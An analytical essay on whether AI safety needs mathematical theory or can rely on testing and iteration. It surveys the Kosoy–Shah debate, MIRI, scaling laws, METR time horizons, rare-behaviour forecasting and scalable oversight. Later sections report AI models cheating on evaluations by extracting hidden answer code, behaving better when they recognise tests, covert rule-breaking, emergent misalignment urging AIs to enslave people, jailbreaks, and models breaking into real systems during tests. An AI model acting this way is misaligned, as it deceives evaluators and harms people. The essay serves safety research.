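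He thought proof had played only a small direct part, but that research on it had influenced how programmers worked. They had learned to build programs from a few simple structures, to declare the type of data each variable could hold and to hide the details of one part from the others. These habits make a program easier to reason about, even if nobody writes a proof. A programmer who follows them is better placed than the medieval mason, because the people who devised the rules knew why they worked.

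Hoare's paper is good evidence that people can make useful and fairly reliable software without proving it correct, but much weaker evidence that informal reasoning is enough. Review is informal reasoning, but testing is empirical, as is fixing the errors that customers report, and defensive programming is a kind of safety factor. Compilers had been through all of these, as well as decades of use by expert programmers, and Csmith still exposed hundreds of bugs in them.

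The program that flew the Space Shuttle is perhaps the best candidate for a counterexample. Its programmers became famous for leaving so few errors in it. They relied heavily on inspecting one another's work, and when they found an error, they looked for the flaw in their process that had let it through. But they also tested the program extensively, and the Shuttle carried a backup program written by a different company in case they had missed something.

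People also tolerate failures in ordinary software that they wouldn't tolerate in a bridge. If a word processor crashes, the user restarts it and the maker releases a fix. Hoare's practices work well for faults that turn up in normal use, because users report them. They work less well when an attacker, like Mallory, is looking for a fault that ordinary users never trigger. The fix may also come too late. Updated phones stopped reinstalling their Wi-Fi keys, but the update couldn't protect messages that somebody had already read.

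## Does the safety of a superintelligence have to rest on mathematical theory?

Hoare's account of reliable software depends on people surviving each failure and then fixing its cause. Vanessa Kosoy has argued since 2018 that people may not get that chance with a superintelligence, so they need a mathematical theory of such systems before they build one. Rohin Shah disputed this in their 2019 exchange, where they also argued about the bridge. He accepted that engineers use theory heavily but doubted that it would guarantee that advanced AI is safe.

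### Kosoy's three reasons

Kosoy thinks people might get only one attempt at building a safe superintelligence, and would then have little evidence for the assumptions behind their design. They would also struggle to use what they had learned from weaker AI systems, because without a theory nobody knows which findings carry over. With so much at stake, Kosoy thinks they should make the design as reliable as they can in the time that competing projects leave them.

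She still sees a role for experiments. She expects researchers to estimate some quantities in the theory by studying brains, evolution and weak AI systems, with cautious margins for error, and she wants tests as a last defence in case a mistake gets through the analysis. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she adds that theory and experiment together can support extrapolation even when theory alone can't produce the numbers. The work of Froude and Hodgkinson supports this, since each had an incomplete theory and got the missing numbers from tests.

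Her point about weaker systems is the hardest to answer. She told Petillo that a measured trend can hold until a *phase transition*, an abrupt change to a different kind of behaviour. Measurements of how easily water flows at 20, 15, 10 and 5 °C would give a smooth curve, with no sign that water stops flowing just below zero. But a theory helps only if it includes the transition, and Moisseiff's excellent theory of suspension bridges didn't include flutter.

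The argument about a single attempt concerns the first AI system that could overpower the people running it. If that system is unsafe, nobody may be able to switch it off and try again, whereas developers can run weak systems as often as they like. Kosoy compares the problem to a mission to Mars. Engineers test the modules on Earth in conditions as close to the real ones as they can manage, and then need theory to know what those tests imply for the flight.

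The comparison shows why a theory is more valuable when there is only one attempt, but that doesn't make the theory easier to find. Mission planners already have Newtonian mechanics. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere also had only one attempt, and they could calculate an upper limit because they knew roughly how nuclei collide, but nobody has equivalent knowledge of how minds work.

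The argument from high stakes has the same limitation. It shows how much reliability people should want, but not which method will provide the most by the time they need it. Another researcher in these discussions thought developers would almost certainly deploy advanced AI with less confidence than anyone would like. If so, a standard that only a proof could meet doesn't help much in choosing what to work on.

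Shah asked Kosoy whether she meant that people ought to have proofs or that they would fail without them. She said she meant both to some degree, but called the second claim plausible and far from certain. She also thought that finding out whether it was true would take a mathematical theory. This position is awkward to defend because, if she is right about that, her own case for theory rests for now on informal reasoning.

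### Proof as a sign of understanding

A participant in the August 2019 open thread had a different reason for expecting disaster without proofs. If nobody can prove anything about a system, the participant argued, probably nobody understands it well enough to predict whether it is safe. The proofs themselves would play a fairly minor part, in this participant's view.

The participant's example was a program that sorts a list. Twenty numbers can arrive in about 2.4 quintillion orders, far too many to test. But a list is sorted if no number is larger than the one after it, so only 19 pairs have to be in order. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its proper place among those it has already sorted. If the sorted numbers were in order before this step, they are in order after it, so the whole list is in order at the end. A programmer needs that observation to design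 the program, and it is also most of the proof. The participant expected that once researchers understood what "aligned" means, they could likewise build a system that was aligned by construction, and that a team of experts could prove it in a year or two.

Sorting may be an unusually favorable example. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about nine times the effort of designing and writing it, and Klein expected the ratio to be nearly three even for a second kernel. A small team could still do that in two years, so the participant's estimate holds, but only for a program whose developers already knew exactly what it should do.

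The participant also claimed that no engineering discipline gets most of its confidence from testing. In this view, engineers use the principles that govern a system to design it to be safe, then run tests to catch mistakes such as mixed-up units or an overlooked phenomenon. An opponent in the thread pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests.

The history supports the opponent more than the participant allowed. Fairbairn's tests did much more than double-check the tubular bridge, and Durand and Lesley's tests replaced a missing theory of blades. Still, all three engineers knew which quantities mattered. So the participant seems right that tests need some understanding behind them, but wrong that the understanding usually comes first.

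The participant also complained that AI has no safety factor. An engineer who is unsure of a beam can make it twice as strong. Nobody knows what number to double to make an AI system safer, or even whether adjusting a given part will make the system more or less reliable.

Developers can instead reduce the load on a system by giving it fewer permissions or letting it run for less time before somebody reviews its work, much as an owner can put fewer books on a shelf that might not hold. These limits probably reduce the risk. But developers can't calculate a safety factor without knowing how much the system can bear, and they have no published figures for that, as there are for the strength of pine.

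### What Shah would rely on instead

Shah thought that in practice confidence in safety often comes from tests. His main objection to guarantees was that they need assumptions, and assumptions about a complicated world tend to be false. He said physicists avoid this problem because they mostly try to describe what they observe. Proving that an AI system is safe requires assumptions about people, institutions and everything else the system might affect. Shah thought the usual choice would be between proving nothing and proving something from false assumptions.

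Shah also thought that people can say more in words than in formulas. A mathematician might assume that a function is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. This assumption is exact, but it may not be true of the real world. "A human thinking for a day is safe" is vague, but he thought that allowing assumptions of this kind made it much easier to find one that is mostly true.

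Kosoy replied that this assumption could be part of a theorem. In her example, a function *h* stands for what a person would decide after a day's thought. Suppose someone has proved that a certain kind of neural network can learn any function in some class *F* to a given accuracy. If *h* belongs to *F* and its decisions are safe in some defined sense, then a network trained to imitate the person is safe too. She admitted that the example was trivial given the theorem about networks, which nobody had. Shah expected to find at least one of the linking assumptions implausible.

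Writing the argument out formally does make it easier to criticize, because readers can ask whether *h* belongs to *F* and what "accuracy" means. In learning theory, accuracy often means a low error rate on cases like those in training. A system with an error rate of one in a thousand would have only a 37% chance of making a thousand independent decisions without a mistake, and the theorem might not cover decisions of a new kind. Someone told only that the system imitates a careful person might not think to ask about either problem. But if the answers are bad, the formal argument is no safer to rely on than the informal one.

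Shah's other example was programming. He doesn't build mathematical theories of how to write code, yet he extrapolates well to programs he has never written. Kosoy answered that her own everyday reasoning about code is informal only in the sense that most published mathematics is. She could explain each step, and could turn the reasoning into a proof if she had to. She also often chooses an algorithm because somebody has proved that it works. For physical systems, where the assumptions are never exactly true, she would calculate how far they can be wrong before the result fails, and check that the actual errors are within that margin.

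The evidence from software doesn't fully support either of them. The designers of Chord thought they could have proved seven properties, and all seven were false. People often can't tell whether they could formalise an argument until they try. Programmers like Shah do extrapolate well, but they run the program and find out within seconds when they are wrong.

### Why a sandwich needs no theory

Kosoy mentioned that she had made a sandwich that morning without building a mathematical theory. Shah replied that the ingredients had presumably never been in exactly that arrangement before, so she must have extrapolated, and asked why she would trust informal extrapolation about sandwiches but not about AI.

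She answered in an essay, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, that making a sandwich has three advantages that the study of advanced AI lacks. It resembles tasks that people have done since prehistory, so their instincts suit it. It depends on human tastes, which people know from their own experience. And a cook can spoil a few sandwiches without serious harm. She argues that mathematics would help in the study of advanced AI because it makes reasoning easier for others to check and favours simple explanations over human-centred ones, so people need less evidence to reach the right answer.

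The essay also contains a useful counterexample in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Deep learning is unlike anything in human prehistory and has little to do with human tastes, yet its inventors succeeded with only modest use of theory because trial and error is easy with software. This suggests that being able to fail and try again matters much more than the other two differences, so the dispute again depends on whether people will get more than one attempt.

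A mathematician commented that the essay made mathematics sound too tidy, since research in pure mathematics can be fuzzy and intuitive. The commenter was also unsure whether AI safety needed any advanced theory. Kosoy agreed that mathematicians use intuition, but said they find it much easier to agree on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is. The OAEP episode mostly supports her, since other cryptographers accepted Shoup's correction.

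### Twenty-one coin flips

Shah also argued that people might do better with an imperfect method than with a perfect one that isn't ready. Suppose somebody will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to name the side that comes up more often without seeing the flips. Machine A is easy to build, but it has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes a mistake, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

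About 34% of all series end 11 to 10, and errors change the result in about 9.5% of those, which makes machine A wrong in 3.2% of all series. Changing the result at a wider margin takes at least two errors in the same direction, which adds only another 0.2%. So machine A names the right side about 97% of the time. Machine B is right whenever you finish it, but you have a 50% chance of finishing and otherwise have to guess, so you are right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. You would need a 93% chance of finishing machine B to match machine A.

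This calculation treats the errors as independent. Knight and Leveson's programmers showed how risky that assumption is, so it is worth seeing what happens when machine A still misreports 1% of flips but the errors are related:

| How machine A's errors fall | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 97% |
| All 21 flips wrong together, in one series out of 100 | 99% |
| One error at a time, only in series that end 11 to 10, and always against the winning side | 79% |

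The last row is the worst possible case. Machine A makes an average of 0.21 errors per series, and a wrong answer requires at least one error, so it can't be wrong more than 21% of the time. Even at that rate, it is wrong less often than machine B. Correlation between the flips therefore doesn't overturn Shah's conclusion.

A different kind of correlation can bring machine A's accuracy below 75%. You know the 1% figure only from practice flips. Suppose that, with probability *q*, machine A works well in practice and then names the wrong side when the answer counts. It is then right about 0.97 × (1 − *q*) of the time, which falls below 75% once *q* exceeds about 22%. More practice flips won't help you estimate *q*, because the machine behaves well in practice either way. A *q* of 22% would be absurd for a coin-reading machine, but people disagree about what the figure should be for an AI system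 that can recognise a test.

The example is also forgiving because the machine can misread several flips and still get the majority right. If a single misread flip meant failure, machine A would succeed over 21 independent flips 81% of the time, and its chance of success would drop below machine B's at the 69th flip. Shah warned that he meant the example only to show why somebody might choose the riskier option, not to model AI research in full.

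### Does "deception" have an exact definition?

The two sides of the 2019 thread also disagreed about whether there is anything exact to prove. The advocate of testing doubted that words like "deception", "aligned" and "want" have clean formal definitions. These words do have clear cases at the extremes, which a tester can recognise. A checker that catches blatant lies is useful even if nobody can classify every half-truth, but proving that a system never deceives anyone would require deciding whether each half-truth counts as deception.

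Kosoy expects better definitions to turn up. She thinks that intelligence and values are natural concepts, and conjectures that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories. The concepts needn't have exact boundaries. Astronomers calculate with the sun's centre of mass even though nobody has decided exactly which particles belong to the sun.

Kosoy turned the complaint about vagueness against Shah, who wanted researchers to concentrate on *intent alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. Suppose a system infers its user's wishes from his behaviour, but starts from a bad theory of human behaviour and gets them entirely wrong. Is it trying to do what he wants and making a mistake, or is it pursuing something else? Kosoy said the answer depends on how people interpret the system, but the system's safety doesn't. Shah didn't count this system as aligned.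 He agreed that some cases are ambiguous, but thought most would be clear to somebody with all the facts.

A rough definition of safety is probably good enough for testing a system that isn't working against the test. But if developers keep changing a system until a checker no longer flags it, they may end up with one whose behaviour the checker can't classify. Being able to recognise clearly safe and clearly unsafe behaviour is then much less useful.

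A proof doesn't have to cover everything we mean by "safe". One defender of theory conceded that nobody should expect to prove that an AI will be beneficial, and hoped instead for supporting results, such as limits on certain kinds of error. Proof has worked this way elsewhere. The seL4 researchers proved that their kernel's code matches its specification, and left it to other arguments to establish whether people should want such a kernel.

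Shah said he would change his mind if he saw a mathematical definition that captured safety without passing the difficulty on to another undefined term, or a program he trusted to label any AI system safe or unsafe. The program could use any amount of computing power and could reject some safe systems, as long as it wasn't too cautious.

### The criticism of MIRI's research

MIRI made the most sustained attempt to build such a theory, under the name *highly reliable agent design*. Its researchers looked for exact accounts of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, including about itself and about the world that contains it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that people defended this work for four different reasons:

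- It might produce some useful results, whether or not it is the best use of researchers' time.
- It might make researchers less confused about what minds are, even if they never complete a theory.
- It might let them build at least one advanced system that they understand from the ground up.
- It might let them predict how any advanced system will behave, including one that somebody else trained by trial and error.

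One of the last two is a "there exists" claim, and the other is a "for all" claim. An objection to one of the four may not apply to the others, which helps explain why the argument lasted so long.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published his doubts about MIRI's work. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to trust. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. He thought MIRI's work was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would resemble the machine learning of the day.

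Dewey also gave weight to other experts' lack of interest. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and their reviews were mostly unfavourable. He partly recognised that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, though he believed it was good philosophy.

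He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help if researchers did little other safety work. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought training AI systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. Even so, he favoured some funding for MIRI's research, since few others would pay for it.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he didn't expect an advanced AI system to be free of bugs or literally proven safe. He worried about early design choices that look small but are hard to undo. In the 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Soares hoped that basic theory would help AI designers as probability theory and information theory already had.

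That is a more modest claim than the one people often attribute to MIRI, and Dewey's objections don't refute it. They do weaken the stronger claim that safety is impossible without this particular research. MIRI later moved towards influencing policy because, according to Kosoy's interview with Petillo, its researchers no longer expected to have time to finish the theory. That decision makes Shah's question about which machine will be ready in time harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that a theory is unnecessary.

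### Learning from each system in turn

AI developers have mostly followed neither MIRI nor Kosoy. OpenAI explained why in a 2025 statement on its approach to safety. It had once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which would have left little to learn from earlier systems. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more capable systems, and said that developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It therefore favours releasing systems in stages and correcting the problems that appear.

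A participant in the earlier online discussions argued for this policy on the grounds that before an AI system fails catastrophically, weaker ones will fail less badly for the same underlying reason, and people will notice, work out the cause and fix it. For example, a system that schemes against its developers must at some point have learned that scheming works, and the developers could catch it while it was still bad at scheming.

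Opponents replied that some problems may not have a mild early form. A system might pursue a goal that only approximates what people want. While the system is weak, the same actions serve both goals, so it looks well behaved. Once it is capable enough to find strange ways of achieving its own goal, the actions that serve that goal are no longer the ones people want. The defender of iteration hoped that developers would recognise this danger from simpler cases, such as recommendation systems that learned to maximise clicks in ways that harmed users, but admitted that the argument couldn't support more than 99% confidence.

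Kosoy told Petillo that the leading laboratories change a system until a problem goes away, which she called a "bandaid". Her example was *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. When developers block one, users find another.

Aviation is the best example of iteration making a complex system safe, and it also shows how people can fail to heed a warning. Regulators let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. They could still correct that mistake after the second because each crash, however terrible, was limited to one aircraft. Developers of a superintelligence can count on a similar chance to correct their mistakes only if its worst failures are also limited.

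They would also need to know that they had fixed a cause and not a symptom. Developers who block a jailbreak learn only that one prompt no longer works. To predict whether the next model will resist the next prompt, they need to explain why the old prompt worked and be able to test that explanation on models they haven't patched. The explanation doesn't have to be a theorem. Fairbairn learned from his upside-down tube that thin plates buckle, and he designed a bridge using that knowledge long before anyone could calculate when such plates would buckle.

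## How well do findings on one generation of AI predict the next?

Kosoy argued that without a theory, nobody knows which findings on weak AI systems will carry over to strong ones. People who want to learn from each system in turn are betting that enough findings will. Since 2020, researchers have often extrapolated from smaller, older or less-used models, so anyone can check their predictions. They have been better at predicting what models can do than how models will behave.

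### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more text, more computing power or a larger model. Researchers fit it to the losses of many models. A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it.

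In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that fitted very well, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. According to these laws, a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the developer should increase both about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Their formula for the loss was

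*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. In the formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to the loss and its limited text adds 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, so with a similar amount DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for that model. Hoffmann's team built it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests, including a broad exam called MMLU, where it scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. The team had fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so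 Chinchilla, with 70 billion, tested whether it held for much larger ones.

Hoffmann's team suspected that the earlier researchers had used a poor schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes for its difference from the 2022 result. The earlier team had left out the computation in a model's last layer, which is a large share of the total only in small models. They had also used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and hadn't adjusted other training settings to each model's size. When Porian's team corrected all three problems, they got the 2022 result.

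Froude had a similar problem, since friction makes up a larger share of a model ship's resistance than of a full-size ship's. But he knew this and subtracted the friction before scaling up. Kaplan's team had no similarity law they could use to work out what to subtract, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the fit, which was good.

Loss has otherwise been fairly predictable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular skills are harder to forecast. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed attempts to predict performance on specific tasks and found that it followed a simple trend only 39% of the time.

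Prediction is difficult partly because smooth improvement at each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often a model finishes it. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61% of the time. Somebody who records only finished tasks will see almost no progress before the jump.

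### Three answers for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret than loss. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

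As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people, and then has a model attempt all the tasks. It fits a curve that can be written as

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success declines. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. A long time horizon is therefore little evidence that a model is reliable enough for work where a mistake is dangerous.

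In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and fitted the trend again. The table gives the doubling times it found and the growth that each would produce over two years:

| Models in the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, 13-fold | 196 days, 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days, 21-fold | 131 days, 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, about 100-fold | 89 days, about 300-fold |

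Both columns cover nearly the same period of progress. Extrapolating two years ahead gives either 13-fold or 300-fold growth, depending on which models one includes. Even for models since 2024, switching to the new tasks triples the projected growth. People had timed themselves on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

The trend has predicted well over short intervals. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was checking. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which it called on-trend. This wasn't a demanding test, since the margin of error ran from 75 to 350 minutes, or more than two doublings.

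By June 2026 METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if attempts with cheating are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

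In November METR published another update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff reportedly found none of the designs useful.

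### From benchmarks to real work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a computer can check, but much real work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that because of this difference, people who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He also says the gap is growing, especially for tasks at which AI must succeed 80% of the time.

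He relies partly on data from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, more than doubled in seven months.

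If the two groups of tasks take about three and six hours, METR's curve roughly suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with Naam. The measured trend seems to be a reasonable guide to how fast the 50% horizon grows on real work, but to greatly overstate its length. It is a worse guide to reliability, which matters more for safety.

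### How did the forecasters do?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The questions included how well AI would score on three benchmarks, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later compared the predictions with what happened. On average, the AI experts had given a probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025.

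These four questions suggest that expert intuition was a worse guide to the next three years than a trend line, and that skill at forecasting other subjects didn't help. But there are only four, two of them about mathematics, so they can't show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

People who used the trend lines made mistakes in both directions. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. In August, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days.

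Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The post says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

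METR thought that AI's own contribution to Anthropic's research caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of that figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. If it is right, every trend line above has a weakness. Extending a line through past results means assuming that whatever produced them will continue at the same rate. If AI systems increasingly do the research, the cause of progress changes during the period being forecast, and the earlier results don't show by how much.

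### Forecasting a rare failure

A model's safety depends on what it does with its abilities, including in cases that testers rarely see, so we can't conclude from a longer time horizon that a model is safe.

Chatbots answer billions of queries a day. By the rule of three, a thousand test queries without a dangerous answer can rule out only failure rates above about three in a thousand. At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way past this limit in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a request usually still assigns the harmful answer a small probability, which researchers can measure even if that answer never appears.

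They call it the *elicitation probability*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assumed that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c*/*n*^*k*

where *c* and *k* are constants. They estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous queries in a small test. Suppose, for example, that *Q* is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by another third each time *n* grows tenfold. For 10,000 queries *Q* is about 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is about 1.7%. The riskiest query in the larger group is then a real danger, although every query in the test looked nearly harmless.

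This formula has some theoretical support, unlike a line drawn through falling bug rates. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three known patterns, and the researchers gave reasons to expect one of them here.

One test of the method used generated queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 of these queries, the method forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

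The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, instructions that give a model a role such as sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They took the questions on which no prompt in the small test had made the model favour the bad answer, and forecast the highest probability of a bad answer that any prompt in the larger set would produce. Their average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and answers to multiple-choice questions may be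 a poor guide to what a model does when it can act.

The longest extrapolation they checked covered three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six, though they thought the method could extend to billions with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries once they learn what works. Each forecast applies to one model, so a developer who trains a new one has to measure everything again.

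### Can a weaker model watch a stronger one?

Developers hope to use trusted models to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats this as a game between the two and rates the players with *Elo scores*, the rating system used in chess. A player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11. The paper first checks the framework on a version of the game Nim, then applies it to four other games. Two of these are Debate, where a judge has to work out which of two players is telling the truth, and Backdoor Code, where an overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program.

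In four games where a weaker model oversees a stronger one, a player's score rises linearly with its general ability but levels off at both extremes, where the player is too weak to do the task at all or so strong that more ability no longer helps. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games. The chance fell further when the overseen model was stronger still.

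These figures are discouraging for such a popular plan, but they come from four simplified games, and developers would not have to use the same rules. The shape of the curve matters more for extrapolation than the figures do. Someone who had only tested models on the sloping part couldn't tell from those results where the curve levels off at the top, or whether the overseer or the stronger model will get there first.

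### Bad code and bad advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a change in behaviour that no trend had led them to expect. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave people or gave users dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were like this, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

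They called this *emergent misalignment*. In one control experiment they kept the same insecure code but had users ask for insecure code to use in teaching a computer security class. The bad behaviour almost disappeared, so the code itself can't have been the whole cause. The model seems to have learned something more general from harming users who hadn't asked for insecure code.

Researchers who tested a cheaper model first would probably have missed the problem, because GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect unless it had to answer in the form of code. But once researchers knew what to look for, they found it widely. Later in 2025, another group produced it in models with only half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers traced it partly to an internal pattern associated with villainous characters, and found that a small amount of good training data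 could largely reverse it.

Emergent misalignment is evidence against using common sense to predict a model's behaviour from its training data, since it seemed obvious that training on code would mainly affect code. It is much weaker evidence against experiments on small models, which proved useful for studying the effect after researchers had found it in a larger one.

### A model that recognises the test

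All of these extrapolations assume that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Unlike a bridge deck in a wind tunnel, a language model may recognize from an artificial-looking request that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning showed such awareness and found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during training.

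Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at the same 10% rate in tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate will be 7.9%, and if it recognises 99%, the rate will be 0.1%. This would look like progress in safety, although the model's behaviour in use hasn't changed.

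A real model may mention a test without behaving differently, or recognise one without writing that down. But Apollo and OpenAI have evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In 2025 they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned being tested, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

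METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment. METR found the model's fairly obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch that, it could probably also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer failures in testing are good news for most machines, but with these models people can't interpret a drop in failures without knowing its cause, and METR says this requires access to a developer's internal systems.

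In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The developers had wrongly assumed that the tests were isolated from the outside world. A model that mistakes a live system for part of a test may attack it even if it would refuse to do so in ordinary use.

### How far do findings generalise?

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has argued both that larger AI systems will differ qualitatively from smaller ones and that experimental findings from the smaller ones will often still hold. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) summarises the first argument, that scaling up a system can give it abilities nobody designed or intended. For example, simpler methods usually beat deep learning when data are scarce but fall far behind when data are plentiful. Someone who compared them only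 on small problems would therefore have chosen the wrong method for large ones.

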